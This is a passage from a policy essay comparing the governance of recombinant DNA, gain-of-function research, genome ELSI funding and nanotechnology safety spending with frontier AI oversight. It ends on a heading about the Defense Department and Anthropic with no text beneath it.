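NIH's June 1976 guidelines followed the Asilomar plan closely. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. They also called for biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. Work with monkey genes needed stricter containment than work with most plant genes, because primate DNA seemed more likely to carry something that could infect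 people. NIH refused to fund some experiments, such as splicing in genes for powerful toxins.

A researcher who wanted a grant had to classify the planned experiment under these rules. A biosafety committee at the university checked the classification and the laboratory, and NIH staff checked them again. Hard cases and changes to the rules went to the national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in 1974. It met in public and advised NIH's director, who made the final decision. Almost all its early members were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it and brought in more outsiders, and NIH required the university committees to include people from outside the university.

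The penalty for breaking the rules was losing grants. NIH imposed it in 1981 on Martin Cline, a UCLA doctor who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval. The threat works well on academic biologists because they usually can't get that much money elsewhere.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

On the evening that officials announced the guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard and MIT are in Cambridge, and Vellucci didn't think that NIH and the universities should settle the matter on their own. Cambridge set up a review board of residents and threatened to ban the research completely if the board couldn't agree on rules that the city council would accept.

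The board met twice a week through the fall of 1976. Scientists explained their experiments to people with no training in biology, and on other evenings supporters of competing safety plans debated in public. In February 1977 the council voted unanimously to let the work go ahead under the board's rules, which were stricter than NIH's. The rules required regular inspections and a five-person city committee on biohazards. Because they were city law and not a condition of a grant, they applied no matter who funded the research.

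This was "operating room" politics, in Gormley's terms. Cambridge residents depended on experts, but they heard from experts who disagreed, and they had months to ask questions, more time than most legislators get on any subject.

Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry. It's hard to know how much the rules contributed, since companies had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT anyway. But the rules didn't drive the industry away, as many scientists had feared they would.

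### Why Congress passed nothing

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, most of them in 1977. The main ones, from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, would have applied safety rules to everyone, including private companies. Kennedy wanted a new commission to run the system, while Rogers preferred to leave it with the health department.

Many of the scientists who had accepted NIH's guidelines lobbied hard against the bills. They expected to learn a lot about the risks in the next few years and worried that Congress would be slow to update a law when the evidence changed. They also wanted any federal law to override local ones like Cambridge's, and so lost the support of people who thought towns should decide for themselves.

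New evidence then made the danger look smaller. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever researchers put into it. Other work suggested that bacteria sometimes pick up foreign genes in nature. Kennedy stopped backing his own bill that September, and by the end of 1978 the effort in Congress had failed. This fits Lavertu's finding that a short burst of public attention does little to change the law.

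### How companies escaped the rules

Because the bills failed, Genentech and the big drug companies could legally ignore the guidelines if they took no NIH money. A venture capitalist and a biologist had founded Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with the new technique.

Most companies said they would follow NIH's safety rules. From 1980 NIH ran a voluntary scheme in which they could submit their plans for review, and it promised to protect their trade secrets. Following the national standard would put a company in a better position if someone sued it after an accident, and compliance made a new law less likely. Companies would also need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell any drug they made. But NIH did not fund these companies, so it could not withdraw a grant if one broke its promise.

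### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH loosened the guidelines substantially in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special approval. It did so mainly because the feared accidents hadn't happened and experiments designed to test the worst cases had mostly been reassuring. Scientists were also tired of the paperwork and could see companies and foreign laboratories moving ahead without it.

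Many of the people who judged the evidence wanted to do the experiments, so it's fair to be a little suspicious of their judgment, but it seems to have been correct. Biologists have used recombinant DNA for half a century, and nobody has traced an epidemic to the ordinary gene splicing that worried Berg. In the early 1980s, the advisory committee also turned down a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, so NIH kept the power to tighten them.

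NIH's safety rules remain a condition of its grants, although NIH now plans to replace them. A draft policy it published in August 2026 would cover natural disease-causing microbes as well as altered ones, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. Universities would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance every four years and list the current members of their biosafety committees on their websites, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026). NIH took comments on the draft until October 19.

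### What self-regulation did well and what it left out

Defenders of Asilomar can point out that scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had been hurt and when almost nobody else knew enough to do it. NIH had rules in place within two years of Berg's letter, much faster than Congress would have acted. The rules were specific enough to follow in a laboratory, and NIH could change them as it learned more.

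Critics object that a group of biologists decided which questions counted at Asilomar. The organizers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and deliberately set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. This made agreement possible in a few days, but it also left out whether anyone should pursue some of this work at all and who would profit from it. People who lived near the laboratories had no say at Asilomar.

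Critics are right that Asilomar shut out ethical and social questions, but the exclusion wasn't permanent, partly because NIH had built a public committee that could consider those questions later. In 1980 leaders of three national religious organizations wrote to President Jimmy Carter about genetic engineering, and a presidential commission took up the subject. NIH's advisory committee later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy in public.

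The scientists' own rules were a good first draft, and they lasted because Cambridge, Califano and others forced changes to how the system worked and who took part in it. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing is never enough to earn public trust, which is a slightly stronger claim than this history supports.

### The bird flu experiments and the first funding pause

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped fund both teams. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature, but critics thought an accident could start one.

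"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, so the argument has always been about a small, badly defined part of it. The bird flu case at first resembled Asilomar, because flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year. New US policies followed in February 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax that they believed was dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither case involved gain-of-function research, but both made it harder to dismiss the risk of laboratory accidents. That fall the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.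 The pause affected 21 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

### Three reviews in five years

The pause ended in 2017 with a new review process. If NIH staff "reasonably anticipated" that a proposal would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, they had to send it to a committee at the health department. The committee weighed the risks against the benefits and gave NIH nonbinding advice.

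By September 2022 the committee had reviewed three proposals, all on influenza. Two were for projects that the 2014 pause had already affected. The committee was willing to approve the third with extra safeguards, but the researchers switched to methods that didn't enhance a virus, and NIH funded that version.

Three reviews in five years could mean that the process worked and scientists stopped proposing risky experiments. The third case is some evidence for that. The low number could also mean that the process missed a lot, and GAO gives reasons to think so. The committee could look only at what NIH sent it, and nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated", which one expert told GAO could mean either "more likely than not" or "certain". The policy also exempted vaccine development and the collection of viruses from nature.

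Outsiders also couldn't check the committee's work, because the department wouldn't say who was on it. Officials had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That was a serious reason for secrecy, but even the auditors couldn't tell whether the members had the right expertise. The public had to trust people it couldn't identify, whereas the Cambridge board had argued its case in front of local residents.

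### COVID-19 and the 2025 order

Trust collapsed after COVID-19. NIH had funded work that altered bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a news report reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so they can't have been its source. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the pandemic started in a laboratory.

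NIH officials made matters worse for themselves by insisting that they hadn't funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. They meant the term as narrowly defined in the 2017 policy, while their critics in Congress meant it in the ordinary sense of the words. Even people who thought the officials were technically right could feel they were evading the question.

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced new rules that would have sent many more experiments to special review. They were due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 Trump signed an executive order that replaced them. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy.

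The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) argued that researchers had used subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight, and that the new order included real enforcement. GAO partly supported this claim in its audit. It found that the old wording left room for subjective interpretation, but did not accuse researchers of exploiting it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other scientists thought it was vague and far too broad.

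NIH stopped taking new applications for such research within two days and suspended existing projects in June. Its staff lacked clear definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* said it was unclear whether the categories in earlier policies would still apply.

This soon led to a fight inside NIH. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous, then removed the ones they considered safe. NIH's second-in-command, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit every project on the original list for a pause. This added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's own reviewers had judged safe, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by the Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF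 Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH replied that the staff had been asked to identify projects and should not have decided which ones were really dangerous.

A temporary pause on everything doubtful is a reasonable first step if someone then sorts the list quickly. The policy for sorting it was due in early September 2025 but didn't appear until July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. Reason (2025) quoted one observer who saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. In the meantime, ASM (2025), the main American society of microbiologists, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that suspending dozens of grants was holding up treatments and diagnostic tests.

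### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Work that only might produce such a result can go ahead after a new national board has checked that it doesn't fall under the ban.

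Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into either category. The board can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or university that gives a false answer can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Grant agreements must also say that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue violators under the False Claims Act. That law is a strong form of "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on outsiders to report violations, because it lets private whistleblowers sue and keep a share of the money.

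The government has to name the board's members, and the board has to publish a report every year. Both requirements address GAO's complaints about the 2017 process. The board's independence is less certain, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it.

The wording is still vague enough that experts could disagree for a long time about what counts as a "substantial risk" or a "significant" harm. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says the way agencies apply the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes an ASM official who would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research.

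How much the country loses from a ban depends on how useful the banned research is, which nobody has settled. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but no such agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. In 2023, GAO had credited research of this type with helping to develop influenza vaccines, so GAO seems to have become more cautious.

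The policy called for the new board by mid-October 2026 and guidance for universities by mid-November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until its own guidance is ready. The clearest result of the executive order so far is therefore a long interruption. The interruption may have prevented an accident, but such accidents are so rare that a year or two without one is very little evidence that it did.

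NIH has also resumed funding related work, on narrower terms. In October it revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred its members from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

### Why attention led to conditions once and halts later

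Both episodes drew a lot of public attention, so attention alone can't explain why they turned out so differently. The contrast between them is also only partial. The recombinant DNA episode began with a pause, and the 1976 guidelines barred funding for some experiments, while the 2026 policy allows some risky work after review. The episodes differ most in who imposed the halt, how wide it was and whether anyone had a plan for ending it.

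Trust explains much of the difference between the 1970s and 2025. In the 1970s, scientists themselves had warned the public about their research, and the harm was still hypothetical. By 2025, more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, many people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory, and politicians believed that NIH had misled them about the research it funded. The history of gain-of-function research alone also supports this explanation. The bird flu experiments got plenty of attention too, but officials still mostly trusted scientists then, and the result was a limited pause followed by a review process.

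Money also mattered, because recombinant DNA promised new drugs, and by the late 1970s investors, universities and cities wanted it to succeed. Research that makes viruses more dangerous has few supporters outside virology, and its benefits are hard to demonstrate, so politicians give up very little by banning it.

Critics in the 1970s could also argue before the Cambridge board or comment on NIH's proposals, and some eventually joined the committees. Under the 2017 process, critics could do little except complain to Congress. Opening the process to the public might not have saved it after a pandemic, but NIH would have had people outside the laboratories who could vouch for it.

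### The limit that private money puts on grant conditions

NIH has power over biologists because they need its money, and that power weakens quickly as they need it less. The July 2026 policy treats the same experiment very differently depending on who funds it and where it is done.

| Kind of research | What the policy does |
|---|---|
| Dangerous work with federal money | Bans the funding |
| Possibly dangerous work with federal money | Allows it after the national board's review |
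| Either kind with private money, at an institution that gets federal life sciences funds | Makes the institution report it every year |
| Either kind at an institution with no federal funds | Encourages similar oversight, and warns that ignoring this may hurt later applications |
| Work done only on computers | Mostly leaves it alone |

According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all of this research would take a new law. Government advisers raised the same problem in 2016, when they asked for ways to oversee risky experiments whoever funded them. NIH's draft biosafety policy goes about as far as a funder can. Under NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a university that takes any NIH money would have to follow the rules in all its biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including work that a company pays for, but a company that has never applied for a grant could still ignore them.

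Most of the important work on frontier models happens at companies that don't need government grants, so grant conditions would barely affect the developers of the most capable models. Conditions could still bind university researchers, nonprofits and anyone who uses public computing time. It would be worth requiring them to write safety plans, for example, or to report accidents promptly.

A government could copy NIH's broader approach and require any developer with a federal contract to let officials test all its frontier models. Contracts are worth more to AI companies than research grants are, and some companies would probably accept this condition. Others could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms earlier in 2026. The companies with the most private customers would find it easiest to refuse, and they may also have the most powerful models.

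The early biotechnology companies' voluntary compliance is a more hopeful precedent, but they expected to need a regulator's approval for their drugs. American AI developers need no such approval to release a model. Biologists also had fairly stable categories, so a laboratory classed as P3 would still be P3 a year later. An AI model can learn to do things that nobody planned for when they wrote the grant.

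Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a system like the one for genetic engineering might suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. For AI that takes enormous resources to build and depends on equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer looks to nuclear technology. Frontier models are closer to the nuclear case during training, which requires huge data centers. Once a company releases the weights, they're closer to recombinant DNA in 1974, when anyone with a modest laboratory could get started. Grant conditions would then bind only the users who take government grants, and a government would need a law to bind the rest.

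## Budget shares reserved for risk research in the genome and nanotechnology programs

When the Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reserved part of the budget for studying the project's effects on society. The US government's nanotechnology program had no such reserve, but its officials published a yearly figure for safety research spending, which critics disputed for years.

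### How the genome project came to reserve 5%

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, took charge of NIH's genome work in October 1988. At a press conference that month, he announced that some of the money would go to research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. According to *A New Social Contract*, a chapter of *The Gene Wars* whose author sat on the program's advisory group, Watson decided this without consulting anyone else at NIH and had about 3% in mind.

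Employers and insurers might use genetic tests against people, and eugenics had already provided the excuse for forced sterilization in America and inspired the Holocaust. Watson wanted to tell Congress candidly about possible abuses and suggest laws against them. He also wanted to protect the project. "It kept us from being attacked," he said of the program, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*.

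*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) repeats a harsher remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The remark comes secondhand from Lori Andrews, a law professor who had fallen out with NIH over the program, so it deserves some caution.

In 1989 Senator Al Gore pressed the Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the genome project, to make a commitment comparable to NIH's, and the department set aside 3%. NIH's share reached 5% in 1991. In 1993 Congress required NIH's genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on this research.

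### What the money bought

Most of the money went to academics. By September 1991, NIH's genome center had funded 25 research and education grants and ten conferences on subjects such as genetic privacy, insurance and the quality of genetic tests. By the end of fiscal 1999, it had spent more than $58 million on the program, and the Energy Department had spent $18.2 million.

The advisory group, called the ELSI working group, did more than steer grants. Its first chair was Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's, a hereditary disease. In hearings on the 1991 budget, Representative David Obey suggested that genome research might have to wait until the law protected genetic information better. He then had Congress direct NIH to develop policy options, which strengthened the members who wanted the group to work on policy.

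The genome program's risk research had its early success with cystic fibrosis. Biologists had just found the gene, and companies could soon sell a test to millions of healthy people who wanted to know whether they carried it. But the test would find only about 70% of carriers. If both partners were carriers, it would identify both only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

Geneticists wanted NIH to pay for trials of how to offer the cystic fibrosis test. The NIH institute responsible for the disease did not fund the only proposal under review, and some people privately feared that cystic fibrosis research would lose its political support because of an argument about abortion. The working group brought experts together and persuaded the genome center's main advisory committee to support trials. NIH then made seven grants to six centers.

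### The end of the working group

Andrews succeeded Wexler in 1995. In early 1996 Francis Collins, who had replaced Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the genome center was interfering with the group's budget and its public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but said there had to be limits, because the group was "not a free-standing commission".

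Collins and his Energy Department counterpart then appointed a committee to review the program. In December 1996 the committee concluded that the working group's job was too broad for one body. It recommended that one committee oversee the grants and another, under the health secretary, advise on policy. The working group's remaining members resigned, and it no longer existed by 1997.

Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to get rid of an awkward adviser. The review committee was right that a group inside a research agency was badly placed to advise the whole government, and the health secretary did charter a committee on genetic testing in 1998. But the groups that advised the genome institute afterward mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities, so the people closest to the research lost much of their public voice.

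### Scholarship or influence?

Critics had complained since the early 1990s that the program produced papers instead of policy. In 1992 a House committee called for a separate commission because the ELSI programs mainly supported academic research. Benowitz reports in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought the program had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". In 2005 the genome institute's own advisers wrote that a federal grant program couldn't properly make policy recommendations to Congress or the president.

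The program's defenders can point to several results. A 1996 health insurance law stopped insurers from treating a genetic risk as a preexisting condition in people who weren't ill, after an ELSI task force had worked on the problem. Dolan and colleagues also credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and, through a government advisory report, to the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. In laboratories and clinics, the research led to better consent forms and to rules for sharing genetic data.

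Dolan and colleagues work at or with a center that the program funds, and they don't try to show what would have happened without the program. Still, the list is long and specific enough to refute the charge that the program had no influence. Critics could more fairly say that the influence came slowly. The discrimination law passed five years after scientists had finished the sequence, and nobody in the program had the power to make the scientists wait for the law.

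### How nanotechnology agencies counted safety research

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of billionths of a meter. It can make materials stronger or more reactive, but very small particles can reach parts of the body that larger ones can't. By 2006, researchers knew that carbon nanotubes could inflame animals' lungs. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, founded in 2001, coordinates federal agencies' work in the field, but it has no research budget of its own and can't tell an agency what to fund.

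Each agency in the nanotechnology initiative reported its own spending on environmental, health and safety research. The official definition covered projects "whose primary purpose" was to understand and address the risks of nanotechnology. Budget officials checked the totals but not the individual projects. The initiative first estimated this spending at about $100 million a year. After criticism that much of it had little to do with risk, the initiative published a stricter estimate of $38.5 million for fiscal 2006, but did not list the projects it counted.

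Andrew Maynard, a physicist who had worked on nanotechnology safety for the government, tried to check the official figure in *Nanotechnology* (Maynard, 2006). He used an inventory of federally funded projects that the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a think tank program, had compiled from agency information. The program's staff sorted the projects by whether they were generally or highly relevant to safety. All the relevant projects cost $30.6 million in 2005, fairly close to the official figure. The highly relevant ones, which dealt specifically with the risks of engineered nanomaterials, cost only $10.8 million, or about 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology research.

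More than three-quarters of the gap between $38.5 million and $10.8 million came from the National Science Foundation, which had reported $24 million but had $2.5 million of highly relevant work by Maynard's count. The comparison was rough because the two totals covered slightly different periods and some agencies had given the project little information.

Clayton Teague, who directed the initiative's coordination office, replied that the government had spent $35 million on risk research in 2005 and would spend $38 million in 2006, according to Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006). He said the spending had grown steadily since 2001. He called Maynard's report thoughtful, but doubted that the government could put one agency in charge of all the research. He restated the total without explaining which projects it included, which was the point in dispute.

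### One year, five different shares

For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), government auditors later read grant applications and abstracts for 119 projects from fiscal 2006 and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. They found that 22 projects, 20 of them from the National Science Foundation, weren't mainly about risk. Many of those used nanotechnology to filter water or clean up polluted soil.

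The auditors blamed the reporting system more than the agencies. In 2005 officials had dropped a category for environmental uses of nanotechnology, so agencies moved those projects to safety, the closest remaining category. The White House science office generally accepted the findings.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative published a safety research strategy that listed 246 projects and put the 2006 total at $68 million. Maynard rated every project on the list in testimony to Congress, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (Maynard, 2008). These counts all cover 2006, when federal spending on nanotechnology research totaled about $1.35 billion.

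| What counts as safety research | Who counted | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything with some bearing on risk | The initiative's 2008 strategy | $68 million | 5.0% |
| Projects that agencies reported as mainly about risk | The initiative's budget reports | $37.7 million | 2.8% |
| The same, minus the 22 misplaced projects | GAO | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Projects on the strategy's list with high or substantial relevance | Maynard | $28.9 million | 2.1% |
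| Projects on that list with high relevance only | Maynard | $12.8 million | 0.9% |

The first step down the table excludes medical and measurement research that might incidentally reveal something about risk. The next removes the water filters and similar projects. Maynard's "substantial" category adds back some work on applications, such as using nanoparticles to deliver drugs to tumors, if it has a clear bearing on safety. His strictest count includes only research aimed explicitly at health, environmental or safety effects, such as a study of how carbon nanotubes damage the lungs. This narrower definition reduces the share to less than a fifth of the figure at the top of the table, with no change in actual spending.

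The strategy's list was broad enough to include the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which Maynard rated as marginally relevant. By his estimate, the laboratory cost $28.6 million a year, more than twice the combined cost of the highly relevant projects. The initiative hadn't published a figure for each project, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the laboratory's cost was included in the $68 million.

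Maynard's ratings are also debatable. He rated a project called "Single Photon Sources and detectors" highly relevant, though it sounds like ordinary physics and he gave no cost for it. The government's list had missed some safety research, and when he used his own fuller inventory, the highly relevant total rose to $20.4 million, or 1.5%.

GAO's $30.5 million is probably the best estimate under the official definition, because its auditors saw more of the agencies' records. It still leaves out useful work, such as 15 studies by the Food and Drug Administration, which has no research budget to report. Maynard's strict count better shows how much research was aimed at the questions regulators needed answered.

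### The National Research Council's criticism and the later share

In December 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, rejected the initiative's plan. In the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*, the committee found that the plan had no clear goals, no budget and nobody accountable for results. It thought agencies had "a vested interest" in justifying what they already did, and that a body responsible for promoting nanotechnology might appear to have a conflict of interest over its safety. According to FYI's *Nano Safety Research Plan Questioned* (2008), the committee also thought the "vast majority" of the 246 projects had "little or no direct value" to people making decisions about the risks.

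Officials objected that the committee had judged a broad coordination plan as if it were a detailed work plan. They added in the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Statement in Response to NRC Report* (2009) that safety spending had reached at least $58.6 million in fiscal 2008, nearly double the 2005 level. This was good evidence that the agencies were not ignoring safety, but the committee had mainly criticized their choice of projects.

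GAO reported in a later audit that spending on nanotechnology risk research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or from 3% to about 5% of the program's budget. Of the 2010 projects the auditors examined, 18% still weren't clearly about risk. That was almost the same proportion as in 2006, so miscounting can't explain why the reported spending more than doubled. Nanotechnology reached the genome project's 5% with no law requiring it, after several years of pressure from outside critics, auditors and members of Congress. Maynard had asked Congress for a minimum of 10%.

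### What a fixed share can and can't do

A reserved share provides steady funding when few people are paying attention. The genome institute's ELSI budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, long after news coverage of the sequencing project had faded, and supporters didn't have to justify the share again every year. The money also paid to train several generations of researchers. The Energy Department, which began reserving 3% in response to Gore, eventually closed its program.

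The legal minimum seems to have become the normal amount. From 2018 to 2021, the institute spent 5.1% to 5.4% of its outside research budget on ELSI. In 1996, the sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the working group after Andrews, asked why the split shouldn't be "50:50".

The amount reserved by a fixed percentage also falls when the budget does. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2025 Budget* lists a request of $2.2 billion, and its *NNI Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* lists $1.45 billion. A fixed 5% share for risk research would have dropped from $110 million to about $73 million, even if the materials already on the market were no safer.

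Reserving money doesn't make the recipients independent, as Andrews discovered. Dolan and colleagues suspect that work critical of genome science may be missing from the institute's grants, and that many of the funded projects may help the institute recruit the public for its research. A fixed share also can't stop research, because an ELSI grant only pays someone to study the consequences. An NIH biosafety rule, by contrast, can keep a university from using its grant for an experiment.

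### Reserving a share of AI budgets

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Chinese experts have since discussed a minimum level of safety funding. A third is a far larger share than either the genome or the nanotechnology program ever spent on risk research. The argument for spending that much is that researchers don't yet know how to control very capable systems, so safety needs basic science as well as studies of AI's consequences.

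By one measure, Britain has already exceeded the genome project's share, because the UK institute's four-year budget was 12% of the money the government set aside for its AI plan in 2025. But no law fixes that proportion, and a minister could raise the reported share by counting more programs as safety.

Congress capped the US center's budget at $10 million, whereas it had set a minimum for ELSI. Making the same $10 million a minimum would have guaranteed the center's budget at no extra cost. A percentage would be worth adding if Congress also named the budget it applied to and required NIST to publish each project counted toward it and that project's cost.

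Reserving a share of government research budgets would not reach most frontier AI research, which companies fund themselves. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. To make companies keep such promises, a government would need a law and auditors who could tell safety research from product development. Telling them apart may be harder than it was in nanotechnology, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it easier to sell.

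## Official opposition to AI safety, 2025 to 2026

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park took place in Paris in February 2025 under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Shivaram (2025) reports in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* that Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." People often leave out "this morning" when they quote the line, which makes it sound more sweeping. Vance added that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the change as "a much-needed paradigm shift".

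The Trump administration's later actions are better evidence of its stance than a speech or its refusal to sign the summit's closing statement. It assigned government lawyers to challenge state AI laws and tried to cut off a company that had limited the military's use of its model. A speech is weak evidence of a government's stance. The refusal is weak evidence too, because Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text dealt too lightly with national security, and still gave its own testing institute a four-year budget later that year.

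The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies, also changed its language on AI. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, compares its statements over several years. In its 2023 code of conduct, the G7 asked developers to invest in safety research and to check whether their models could copy themselves. In 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety". The leaders' main worries were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology.

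Leaving a subject out is closer to neglect than to hostility, and the United States wasn't the only cause of the omission. In late 2023, a year before Donald Trump's election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models. France had proposed those rules 18 months earlier. In between, the French startup Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the AI Act's costs "could kill Mistral".

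### The order against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Trump then sought to block state AI laws in December with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The stated reason was that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies, especially startups, and could make the country lose its lead in AI.

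A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state rules. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

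The order singled out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it also required the commerce secretary to look for laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information. Those could include safety laws such as California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

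States on the commerce secretary's list would lose access to any money in a $42 billion federal broadband program that was not needed to build networks. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI law. The White House was trying to make states drop their own rules with a threat similar to the one NIH had used to make biologists follow safety rules. The legal basis is weaker than NIH's, because Congress created the broadband program to connect homes to the internet, and the order applies the penalty only as far as federal law allows.

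The order also exempts child safety laws, but only from the bill that White House advisers were to recommend to Congress, so the task force could still sue over such a law.

According to MeriTalk, Trump said at the signing that he wanted "one central source of approval" and contrasted the United States with China, where President Xi Jinping has the only vote. No federal body had the power to approve or refuse a new AI model, and the order didn't create one.

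States kept passing laws anyway, and six months later they were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In July 2026 a company, Elon Musk's xAI, rather than the task force, sued to block Minnesota's ban on tools that generate fake nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed, and the court has not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

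The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that only Congress could override those laws. The White House partly conceded this by asking Congress for legislation, but Congress hasn't passed any as of early December 2026. One bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Some trade of this kind probably has the best chance of passing, since an override that offered nothing in return lost 99 to 1.

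### The Defense Department and Anthropic

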